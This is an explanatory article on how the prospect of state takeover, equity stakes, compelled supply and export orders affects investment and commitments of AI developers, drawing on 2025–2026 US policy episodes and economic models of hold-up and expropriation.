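# How the prospect of a state takeover affects investment, safety spending and value extraction in AI firms

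## What is expropriation risk, and why do AI firms face it?

Expropriation risk is the chance that a state takes property, or most of its value, for less than it is worth to its owner. Economists have mostly studied it in land, oil, mining and utilities, where owners invest large sums in assets they cannot move. Since 2025 the risk has also become a concern for the American companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. President Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders have both suggested that the public should own part of these firms, and the federal government has used national-security powers against Anthropic. No government has yet taken over a leading AI developer, but a firm that expects to lose control of its business may build less, spend less on making its models safe, or pay its owners sooner.

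In an interview with TIME magazine on 28 September 2026, Trump warned of poverty and crime in towns that refuse data centres and complained about a large Google facility in Finland, according to News' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026). He also ruled out nationalizing the leading AI laboratories, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, but when TIME asked why the government did not take shares in them, he answered, "I might." A developer deciding in October 2026 whether to build a data centre in Virginia therefore has to consider that the president who wants it to build may later want part of what it has built.

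Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, and its land, building and chips would resell for $4 billion. The developer can walk away before it signs the contracts. Afterwards, $6 billion is a sunk investment, meaning spending that the owner cannot recover by selling the asset or moving it to another use. An even larger share of the cost of training a model is sunk, because the electricity and months of chip time are used up. The developer can recover that money only by selling what the model can do.

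Once a developer has sunk its money into a data centre, the government can demand a share of the profits or cheap computing for its own agencies. The developer will accept any terms that leave it better off than selling up for $4 billion. Economists use the term hold-up for cases like this, in which one party uses its power to worsen the terms after the other has made an investment it cannot undo. The obvious remedy is for the government to promise before construction that it will not do this. But that promise is easy to make before anything is built and tempting to break once the data centre makes money. It also does not reliably bind the next president or Congress. This difficulty in making believable promises is the commitment problem. A government can also come to want better terms after a deal is made. The US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and *OpenAI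 proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Trump was saying he should have asked for more.

In a takeover, the state gains control of a firm by buying or seizing its shares or assets, or by directing its management. Nationalization is a takeover in which the state becomes the owner. A trigger is the event or measured capability at which a takeover becomes lawful or expected, such as a model passing some threshold on a test of cyberattack skill. A trigger can be written into a statute or exist only in people's expectations.

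The compensation rate is the share of the firm's value that the state pays the owners in a takeover. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, and courts usually measure this by market value. For a fast-growing company, the valuation date matters a lot. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and by September it was seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A state with a right to buy at the March price would have paid about 61% of the September figure.

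### Taking value without taking the firm

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships "soft" nationalization. He objects to both on the same grounds. For a firm planning an investment, however, forms of government control differ considerably in what they take, and some of the most likely involve no government ownership.

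In a nationalization, the state takes control of the firm and all its future profits, and the owners receive compensation. With an equity stake, the state gets a share of the profits, and the managers stay in charge unless the shares carry enough votes or a veto. The owners' loss depends on the price the state pays. They lose nothing if it pays the market price, but if it gets the shares free they lose their full value, which is about $42.6 billion for 5% of OpenAI at the March valuation.

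Under compelled supply, the firm's owners keep their shares and the firm may even earn money on the work, but it loses the right to refuse a customer or set conditions on use. For a developer that markets itself as cautious, that right could be worth more than the contract if other customers or its own staff would object to what the state does with the model. Compelled supply also suits models better than oil fields, because the state can use a copy of a model while the firm keeps selling the original.

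An export order removes customers. Unlike a share transfer, it does not give the state what the firm loses, because the sales never happen. Licence conditions make a model's release depend on tests, safeguards or official consent. They harm the firm mostly through delay, which is expensive when a rival may release something better within months.

Owners who lose their shares to the state can claim compensation, but a firm that loses sales because of an export order or a slow licence generally gets nothing, because American courts treat most such measures as regulation. A developer could therefore face a small chance of nationalization at a tolerable price and a much larger chance of uncompensated losses from these other measures, and the uncompensated losses might affect its plans more.

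### What the US government has done and proposed since 2025

The US government was already acquiring shares in other industries when talk turned to AI developers. The Miami Herald reported that it has invested in nearly a dozen companies since Trump's return to office, several of them in critical minerals. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), the government has often taken the shares in exchange for federal money that originally didn't require giving up any ownership. Changing the terms of money already promised is close to hold-up, though the companies agreed to the deals.

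The harshest government confrontation with an AI developer so far was over the use of a model, not ownership of the company. In February 2026 Claude, Anthropic's model, was the only AI model in the military's classified systems. Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until that Friday to grant the military unfettered access. Otherwise, the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act. The first would require companies working with the Pentagon to certify that they did not use Claude in that work. The second is a Cold War law that lets the president make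 companies accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defence.

Washington had used the act during the Covid-19 pandemic to raise output of vaccines and ventilators. This time, a senior defence official told Axios, the aim was to force Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) described a threat to use the software even if the company did not agree. It is doubtful that a court would have accepted this. A defence consultant suggested to Axios that Anthropic could argue that the act covers commercially available products but the Pentagon wanted custom-built software. The two threats are also hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is too risky to have in the supply chain and the other that the Pentagon cannot do without it.

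Amodei refused, and said in a 26 February statement quoted by DW that, to the company's knowledge, the two exceptions had not been a barrier to the armed forces' use of its models. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon made the designation. Anthropic later disclosed the episode in its share prospectus, including the suggestion about the Defense Production Act, as Freedom Bunker reported.

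Two federal courts have since reached different results under different rules. Over the summer, a judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks the department thought its contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the company's good intentions did not matter, because the test was what it does, not why. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of defence work, including work by its contractors, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

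This case partly fits the definition of expropriation risk. A government may choose what it buys, and Hegseth's position was that no company should dictate how the Pentagon makes operational decisions. The threat of compulsion comes much closer to the definition, because the government would have taken control of a product after Anthropic had paid to build it.

The next intervention came on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying, and that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The government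 lifted the curbs on 30 June, after Anthropic had taken steps to meet officials' safety concerns. An order aimed at foreigners thus stopped Anthropic from selling its best models to anyone, including Americans, for about two and a half weeks. The same month, OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, say reports*.

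In early June Sanders also proposed that the top AI companies pay a one-time 50% tax in stock, which would go into a sovereign wealth fund that distributes its gains to the public. Half of the shares would bring the state close to control if they carried ordinary votes, so this comes close to nationalization in the strict sense. Axios' *Trump* (2026) put the stakes under discussion in the industry at 1–5%, which is too little for that.

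On 5 June Trump told reporters on Air Force One that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the companies. He said that he had spoken with all the big firms and that they would probably come to the White House the following week, according to *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), published by the Senate Democrats. The firms had not heard about the plan to meet, according to the title of NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*.

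OpenAI raised the idea of a government stake itself when its chief executive, Sam Altman, pitched it to Trump in early 2025. On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Altman had suggested that leading American developers each put 5% of their equity into a vehicle modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund. That fund invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. The plan would probably need the approval of Congress, according to the Financial Times as relayed in Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*.

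OpenAI's offer to give away a stake worth $42.6 billion can be read as a purchase or as a form of expropriation. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Business Standard that a government stake ahead of a public share offering could ease investors' worries about regulation, though other countries might then demand the same. On this reading, OpenAI is buying reassurance for its investors. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), sees Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies, which would make the stake a payment under threat and so a form of expropriation. Which reading is right depends on what OpenAI expects to happen if it offers nothing, and outsiders cannot observe that.

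A government stake might also protect a firm by giving the state a financial reason to help it grow. Axios pointed out that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion is $60 billion. But the protection looks weak when the stake is this small. A state that owns 5% bears only five cents of every dollar of value it destroys, which is unlikely to deter an official who thinks a model is dangerous.

### Who wants a takeover, and who opposes it

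Advocates of public ownership have different concerns. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. He also mocks the threshold at which Anthropic would have regulators block a model, which he reads as permission to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. Sanders argues that public ownership is fair because the companies built the technology on human knowledge that they used without permission or payment.

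These arguments support different remedies. A fund with non-voting shares could address Sanders's complaint about money, but it wouldn't address Ackerman's complaint, since the same people would still run the companies. The fairness argument gets stronger as profits rise, while the danger argument does so as models become more capable, whether or not anyone is making a profit.

Thierer replies that markets are a process of discovery. If the government co-owned AI systems, he argues, officials would have to decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions get developed, and competition would stagnate. He would address the concerns through broad taxes or generally applicable regulations. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until shortly before the June proposals, has also cautioned against government stakes, partly because of what Democrats might do with them if they won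 power. His worry is a version of the commitment problem, because a company may trust the administration that signs the deal, but whoever wins the next election will control the shares.

### Is there a legal trigger?

As of early December 2026, no American law appears to set a level of AI capability at which the state may take over a developer. The powers that officials used or threatened to use in 2026 rest on broad findings about national defence and security. Trump has rejected detailed AI regulation and told TIME that the Justice Department and the FBI are his guardrail, which means penalties after the event rather than thresholds set beforehand. The voluntary agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed with him at the end of September covers internal controls and outside audits. On 30 November Amodei published an essay calling for a federal law with mandatory testing,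 under which a regulator could ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Such a law would make capability a trigger for a licence condition without affecting ownership.

Model capability may still act as an unwritten trigger for a takeover. Before the February meeting, a defence official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because it needed the company, and that "the problem for these guys is they are that good". The June directive covered Anthropic's two strongest models but not its others, and the administration's request to OpenAI concerned its newest model. If this pattern holds, the takeover hazard (the probability per year of a takeover, given that none has happened yet) rises as a developer's models improve.

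The evidence for this is thin. It consists of three episodes in one year under one administration, none of which ended in a takeover. The Pentagon dispute also has two possible explanations. Elon Musk's xAI signed a contract to bring its model into classified settings at about the same time, and Axios reported no threats against it. Claude was the stronger model in several military uses, by one source's account, but Anthropic had also refused the Pentagon. A developer could conclude either that being ahead attracts state intervention or that refusing the state does, and would need very different precautions in each case.

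## Why would a firm invest less if it expected a takeover?

A developer has to choose its spending before it knows whether a takeover will come. Suppose it invests I billion dollars in a project, such as a training run plus the computing power to sell the resulting model, and the project is then worth V(I) billion. More investment makes the project worth more, but each extra billion adds less than the one before. With no risk of a takeover, the owners gain V(I) − I, so they keep investing until V′(I) = 1, where V′(I) is the value that the last dollar adds.

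Now let the state take over with probability p after the firm has spent the money, and let it pay the owners a share a of the project's value (the compensation rate). The owners keep V(I) with probability 1 − p and receive aV(I) with probability p. On average they gain

(1 − p + pa)V(I) − I,

and they stop investing where

(1 − p + pa)V′(I) = 1.

The owners pay the full cost of an investment, but if the state might take over the firm, they expect to keep only the fraction 1 − p + pa of what it returns. Here p is the probability of a takeover and a is the share of the value they would receive as compensation. An investment that returns $1.20 per dollar is worth making without that risk. With p = 0.3 and no compensation, it returns the owners an average of 84 cents per dollar, so they don't invest.

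For example, suppose V = 20√I, with both in billions of dollars. The condition then gives I = 100 × (1 − p + pa)². Without takeover risk, the firm invests $100 billion in a project worth $200 billion. With p = 0.3 and no compensation, it invests $49 billion and the project is worth $140 billion. If the state pays half the value, investment rises to about $72 billion. Full compensation restores it to $100 billion, though in other settings full compensation can lead firms to invest too much.

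The firm gives up its least valuable spending first, so halving investment lowers society's net gain (value minus cost) only from $100 billion to $91 billion, provided the project is worth as much in the state's hands as in its owners'. The size of the cut depends on the assumption that V rises with the square root of I. If V rose with I to the power 0.8, so that returns diminished more slowly, the same 30% risk would cut investment by 83%, while a power of 0.3 would give a cut of 40%. Nobody has a reliable figure for this exponent in AI, so the $49 billion is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

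The effect also requires that the state take more from a firm that invests more. Suppose there were a 30% chance that the state would take $40 billion whatever the firm did. The owners would expect to lose $12 billion, but the last billion they invested would still add a billion of value for them, so they would continue to invest $100 billion.

### When capability is the trigger

In the example so far, a small project runs the same risk as a large one. Under a capability trigger the probability rises with investment, because bigger training runs tend to produce more capable models. The owners' stopping point becomes

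[1 − (1 − a)p(I)]V′(I) − (1 − a)p′(I)V(I) = 1,

where p′(I) is how much one more dollar raises the chance of a takeover. The second term is new, and it contains the whole of V. The last dollar endangers everything the firm has built so far as well as the value which that dollar adds.

Suppose a firm faces no takeover risk if it invests less than $80 billion, and a 30% risk without compensation if it invests $80 billion or more. Just below the threshold, the owners gain about $99 billion. Crossing it gives them a 30% chance of losing a $179 billion project, an expected loss of about $54 billion. Investing more can't make up for this, because the most they can gain under a 30% risk is $49 billion. The firm therefore stops just short of $80 billion, where the deterrent is strongest.

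The firm also stops short of any other threshold between roughly $8 billion and $100 billion. A $10 billion threshold would hold investment to $10 billion, a far deeper cut than a flat 30% risk causes. The firm crosses the threshold only when it is very low. At $5 billion, for example, it invests $49 billion, because stopping at the threshold would earn it even less. Generous compensation narrows the range of thresholds that hold investment down. Even if the state paid 90% of the value, the firm would stop short of any threshold between about $57 billion and $100 billion.

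Real thresholds are blurrier than this. Suppose the firm knows only that each extra billion dollars it invests raises the chance of a takeover by 0.15 percentage points. It would then invest about $56 billion, at which point the chance is 8.4%. If the chance were 8.4% regardless of how much it invested, it would invest $84 billion. Most of the cut therefore comes from the firm knowing that its own spending makes a takeover more likely. The firm might not spend less overall, because it could move money into sales or into serving its existing models more cheaply, neither of which raises the measured capability.

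### Takeover risk as a higher discount rate

A takeover could come in any year, and a firm values a data centre by adding up profits over many years. Suppose the project earns a profit π each year, the owners require a return r, and the takeover hazard is h. Each year the owners receive π and expect to lose h(1 − a)V, the hazard times the part of the value that the state does not pay for. The project gives them their required return when rV = π − h(1 − a)V, so

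V = π / (r + h(1 − a)).

The hazard therefore has the same effect as adding h(1 − a) to the discount rate. With a 10% required return, a profit of $1 billion a year forever is worth $10 billion. A 5% hazard with no compensation raises the rate to 15% and cuts the value to $6.7 billion. If the state pays 60% of the value, the rate is 12% and the project is worth $8.3 billion. For comparison with the first model, a 30% chance of takeover over five years corresponds to a hazard of about 7.1% a year.

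The risk of a takeover lowers a growing firm's value by a larger share, because more of that value lies in distant years. If the same profit grows by 5% a year, the firm is worth $20 billion without the risk and $10 billion at a 5% hazard. A threatened firm will also favour investments that pay off soon, because its owners are less likely to still hold it in later years. At a 5% hazard, they have a 90% chance of still holding it after two years and a 47% chance after fifteen. A power plant built for a data centre takes decades to earn back its cost, while a new model can do so within a year or two.

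### Why promises do not remove the risk

Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, worked out how much a hold-up can extract. Their example is a printing press that its owner has installed for a publisher at $5,500 a day. If the next-best publisher would pay only $3,500, the first can push the price down by almost $2,000 before the owner turns to someone else. The limit is the gap between an asset's value to its present user and its value to the next one. Their main historical case was General Motors' purchase of its supplier Fisher Body, which they attributed to hold-up. Ronald Coase, among others, later disputed that account. The logic does not depend on this case, but the dispute is a reminder that a contract can leave room for hold-up without hold-up occurring.

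Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) argue in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that no contract can cover every situation, and that ownership is the right to decide in the situations a contract leaves out. A party that expects the other to hold this right expects a worse bargain later, so it invests less now. If the Pentagon owned Anthropic, the company's backers would have less reason to invest in new models. Likewise, the Pentagon has less reason to rebuild its own systems around Claude as long as Anthropic can refuse certain uses. Grossman and Hart advise giving control to the side whose investment matters more. For new AI models, that is probably the developer, as long as private money pays for them.

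Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) described how bargaining power shifts over time in mining and oil. A host country at first offers a foreign company good terms because it needs the company's capital and skill. Once the mine is running, the investment is sunk, the risk of failure has passed and local officials have learned the business, so the government reopens the deal. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. It fits AI less well than industries where one large investment yields output for decades, because an AI model loses its lead within months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A state that seized the first would have needed the company's staff and computing power to get the second. If staff left after a hostile takeover, the state could end up with a model that soon falls behind.

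*Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, is the classic statement of the commitment problem, and patents are one of its examples. Before an invention exists, the promise of a monopoly encourages people to work on it. Afterwards, society would gain by letting everybody use it. Model weights (the numbers that training produces) are similar because an extra copy costs almost nothing. Seizing a refinery might interrupt production, but taking a copy of a finished model doesn't, which makes a government's promise not to take it harder to keep.

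Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall showed in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (1994) how repeated dealing can take the place of a binding promise. If a firm invests afresh every year and the state takes a share s of the value as tax, the state can either seize the project and get the whole value once, after which the firm never invests again, or keep the deal and get the tax every year. A government that values next year's revenue at 90% of this year's will keep the deal when s is at least 10%, and at a 10% tax the firm in the square-root example invests $81 billion a year. A government that values next year's revenue at only half of this year's needs a share of at least 50%, and at that rate investment falls to $25 billion. Officials who expect to lose the next election may be closer to the second case.

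In Thomas and Worrall's own model, the best deal postpones much of the state's reward, so that the state always has future income to lose by taking over the firm. Investment starts low, when little of that income is at stake, and grows as the income builds up.

Repeated dealing protects an AI developer only as long as officials think they will need private money and talent for another generation of models, because they would lose that generation by seizing the firm. If they come to believe that some model will be the last one they need, perhaps because it can do the research for its successors, they no longer have future investment to lose. The protection would then be weakest at the capability threshold, where the firm's incentive to stop investing is strongest.

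### What an AI developer has sunk

Training takes up a large part of a developer's computing, and its cost is largely sunk. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went on serving customers, according to calculations from its share prospectus in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so at a takeover hazard of 7.1% a year, the chance of a takeover within 18 months of an order is about 10%.

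Anthropic rents most of this computing power. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google own the data centres and chips that run its models. Renting usually keeps sunk costs small because a tenant can leave, but Anthropic mostly cannot, so its commitments are sunk almost as firmly as a purchase, though the payments fall due over many years. It has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and must pay the difference if it uses less. According to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, only a material breach by Amazon releases it. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which carries a Reuters report, describes a similar shortfall clause for Google and leases on Broadcom equipment that neither side can cancel except in a default.

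The published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ by more than $380 billion. Reuters' $518 billion total is the sum of six deals in a confidential draft: $161.2 billion for Broadcom equipment, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for AMD. Later totals cover more suppliers and longer periods. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, relaying Fortune, includes capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031. MarketWatch reached $807 billion by adding possible spending to firm commitments, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating that total as a fixed liability. Anthropic published no total of its own until November. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) gives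 the company's first total, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives its latest.

| Total | Date in 2026 | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | 29 September | Six suppliers, over about a decade | CNA |
| $542–567 billion | October | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125–150 billion of reserved capacity | UA.News |
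| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases | Kahn |
| Up to $807 billion | 26 October | MarketWatch's sum of firm and possible spending | IBTimes UK |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after 30 September | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same, updated | EconoTimes |

The last figure is the best single total, but it overstates what Anthropic has irrevocably promised. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) says $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in arrangements that can be terminated or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance. That number is third-hand, from an investment newsletter that quotes a consultancy's reading of the filing. If it is right, about 76% of the total is firmly committed, close to the 80% that Reuters reported for the smaller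 sum in September. One conditional deal is a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda. TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* reports that either side may cancel it because Lambda failed to lease a site in time, though Anthropic says it doesn't currently intend to.

The $895.4 billion leaves out another $150–175 billion of potential payments because those arrangements have no fixed dollar amount, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. The article also reports that the prospectus's own table of contractual obligations totals only about $320.0 billion. The $900.9 billion is therefore best read as a rough total of promises, most of them firm. None of the published figures measures the sunk cost that a takeover would strand.

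The share of costs that a firm can cancel changes the investment model. If it can escape a fraction k of its costs when a takeover comes, it stops investing where

(1 − p + pa)V′(I) = 1 − pk.

If the firm can cancel all its spending after a takeover (k = 1) and receives no compensation, the risk reduces its expected costs and returns by the same proportion, so it still invests the full $100 billion. If it can cancel only 20% (k = 0.2), roughly Anthropic's position in the Reuters figures, a 30% takeover risk reduces investment to about $55 billion, compared with $49 billion if it can cancel nothing.

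A developer that feared a takeover could pay more for contracts that are shorter or easier to cancel. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI (as xAI now calls itself) could cost it as much as $120.5 billion into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, according to the Hindustan Times. Reuters reported that Anthropic could largely cancel an earlier version on 90 days' notice. If that still holds, leaving would cost it about $9 billion. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss partly on $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year ones. Fear of a takeover might therefore lead first to shorter and more expensive contracts, with total spending falling later or not at all. So far Anthropic has mostly done the opposite, increasingly leasing chips directly and moving into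 dedicated data centres.

### Who bears the sunk cost

Shareholders are liable only for what they have put in. If the state seized every Anthropic share without paying, the company would still owe its suppliers, but its former owners would owe them nothing. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and about half before the end of 2030. If the state took over early by buying the shares, most of the bill would therefore pass to it with the company. The owners would be in nearly the same position as if all costs could be cancelled, so the risk of a takeover would do little to discourage them from signing more contracts.

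If the state instead takes the weights but not the company, or stops the company from selling, it is the company that remains bound by the contracts after losing its income. The June 2026 export directive was a mild and short-lived case. Reuters and Mint describe ways out of the contracts after a supplier's breach or a default, but neither mentions a government order. A developer therefore has more to fear from a seizure of its models or a long export ban than from nationalization of its shares at the same compensation rate.

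If the firm stopped paying, its suppliers and their lenders would take the loss. A group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone is financing a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom chips and networking equipment for lease to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that if Anthropic defaults, Broadcom will cover the gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount, up to about $43 billion. If $60 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining $16.5 billion. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA thinks these Google-designed chips would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's, because fewer customers can use them. If so, they have a larger gap, in Klein, Crawford and Alchian's terms, between their value to the first user and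 their value to the next.

Bond investors and Broadcom would also bear some of the risk. The banks plan to sell the debt on the bond market in 2027 (The Daily Upside, *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner*). Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent, at 9% compound interest (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions.

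Moving the loss to suppliers doesn't by itself restore investment. Lenders who expect to lose everything in 30% of cases will ask for $1.43 back on each dollar, to break even on the other 70%. The developer must repay this out of a value it keeps only 70% of the time, so its best choice is again to invest $49 billion. Investment recovers only if suppliers think a takeover less likely than the developer does, or expect the state to honour the contracts. Suppliers that are large government contractors, such as Amazon and Microsoft, might reasonably expect the state to honour theirs.

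The model also assumes that decision-makers care only about money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single share with no claim on profits. Founders who care how the state would use their models would lose something in a takeover that compensation at market value does not cover, so their effective compensation rate is lower than the official one. Founders who trusted the state as an owner would lose less. Because of the control share, the government could also acquire a large block of Anthropic's ordinary stock without being able to run the company, so the hazard of losing profits can differ from the hazard of losing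 control.

### Can competition outweigh the risk?

Competition encourages a developer to invest more, which counters the takeover effect, because a developer that holds back loses customers to its rivals. At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that too little capacity could send customers to competitors and too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay for it. In the square-root example, competition would have to raise the project's value to its owners by 43% to offset a 30% takeover risk and bring investment back to $100 billion. That seems possible in a market where Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in a year. The risk would still reduce investment, though, since the same firm with the same rivals would invest about $204 billion if it faced no threat of a takeover.

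If the state would take over only the developer that crosses the threshold, each firm would prefer a rival to cross it first, and the leaders would slow down as they approached. If one firm's breakthrough would lead the state to take over all of them, a firm gains little by holding back, because another will cross the threshold anyway. The extra deterrent just below the threshold then mostly disappears, leaving only the takeover risk that a firm faces regardless of its own progress. American officials have given no sign of which rule they would follow. Their actions in 2026 affected individual firms, but the proposals for public stakes covered the whole industry.

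A developer may also hope to become too useful or too powerful to take over. Suppose that the chance of a takeover starts at 30% for a firm that invests nothing and falls by 0.1 percentage points with each billion dollars invested. The firm's best choice is then to invest $100 billion, the same as with no risk, because the investment also protects it from a takeover. It still faces a 20% chance of losing everything. The prediction of underinvestment therefore depends heavily on whether spending on AI raises or lowers the risk of a takeover, which the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic does not settle.

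A small risk of takeover can discourage investment more than its probability suggests if it is concentrated on the most successful projects. Investors in AI accept likely losses for a small chance of a huge gain, and that is the outcome in which a state is most likely to step in. For example, a project with a 10% chance of being worth $2,000 billion and a 90% chance of being worth $50 billion is worth $245 billion on average. If the state would seize it without compensation in 30% of the good cases and never in the bad ones, the overall chance of a takeover is only 3%, but the owners lose $60 billion of expected value, about 24%.

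Contracts a firm has already signed give it a reason not to slow down. An opinion article in Common Dreams, written before Anthropic's shares went on sale, argues that non-cancellable commitments together with quarterly reporting to shareholders create "a powerful incentive against any pause". The same reasoning applies to a developer that starts to fear a takeover after it has signed. It must pay for the chips whether or not it uses them, so it will keep training models as long as they bring in more than the remaining costs of making them. A takeover threat made in 2026 can therefore change what a firm orders for 2029 but has little effect on what it runs in 2027.

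There is no sign yet that pressure from the US government has reduced Anthropic's orders. The company signed its $110 billion agreement with Amazon in April 2026, weeks after the Pentagon's threats, and made its SpaceXAI deals between May and October, before and after the export directive. Its share sale on 18 November raised $81.3 billion, and suppliers including Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom put in another $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic might have ordered still more without the threats, but nobody can observe that. It also has reasons for caution unrelated to the state. Amodei says it plans its commitments around a revenue forecast near the 10th percentile of what it expects. Because that already leaves room for disappointing sales, a modest risk of takeover might not change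 its orders.

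## How much has expropriation risk reduced investment where it has been measured?

Economists have estimated how much investment the threat of expropriation prevents among small manufacturers in eastern Europe, farmers in China and Ghana, and oil companies around the world. The estimates range from about 4% to as much as half, and none covers AI developers. As with AI firms, economists can't observe what these owners would have invested without the threat, but they have many more cases to compare.

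Comparisons between countries don't isolate the effect of expropriation risk. *Property Rights and Finance* (Johnson, McMillan and Woodruff, 2002) reports a survey in which small private manufacturers in Poland reinvested 53% of their profits in 1996, while similar firms in Ukraine reinvested 30%. Ukrainian owners had more reason to fear corrupt officials and racketeers, but they also faced higher taxes, less reliable courts and an economy that the state had hardly reformed, any of which could have discouraged them from investing.

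Firms also choose where to invest, so a correlation between expropriation and investment can be misleading. In Hajzler's *Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies*, the countries that have expropriated recently have an unusually large share of their foreign investment in oil and mining, the industries that states seize most often. This is more likely because oil companies have to invest where there is oil than because expropriation attracts investment.

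Seizures are also rare, so fear of one can deter investment for decades without a seizure for researchers to study. The best studies therefore measure the fear or risk of seizure directly and compare owners who are alike in most other ways.

### Profits that owners kept out of their firms

Johnson and colleagues surveyed the owners and managers of 1,471 manufacturers in Poland, Slovakia, Romania, Russia and Ukraine in 1997. They asked what share of the previous year's profits the firm had reinvested, whether the courts could enforce a contract, and whether firms in the same industry made unofficial payments for government services, licences or "protection". They asked about the industry because people rarely admit to paying bribes themselves.

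Among firms that had started from scratch, owners who reported none of these four problems were predicted to reinvest 55% of their profits, while those who reported all four were predicted to reinvest 33.5%, or 39% less. The estimate controls for differences between industries within each country, so it doesn't depend on differences between countries such as Poland and Ukraine. Almost every Russian and Ukrainian owner who answered reported some payment, so the evidence comes mostly from the other three countries. Among firms that had split off from state enterprises, insecurity made no measurable difference, perhaps because most of them were still shrinking after privatization.

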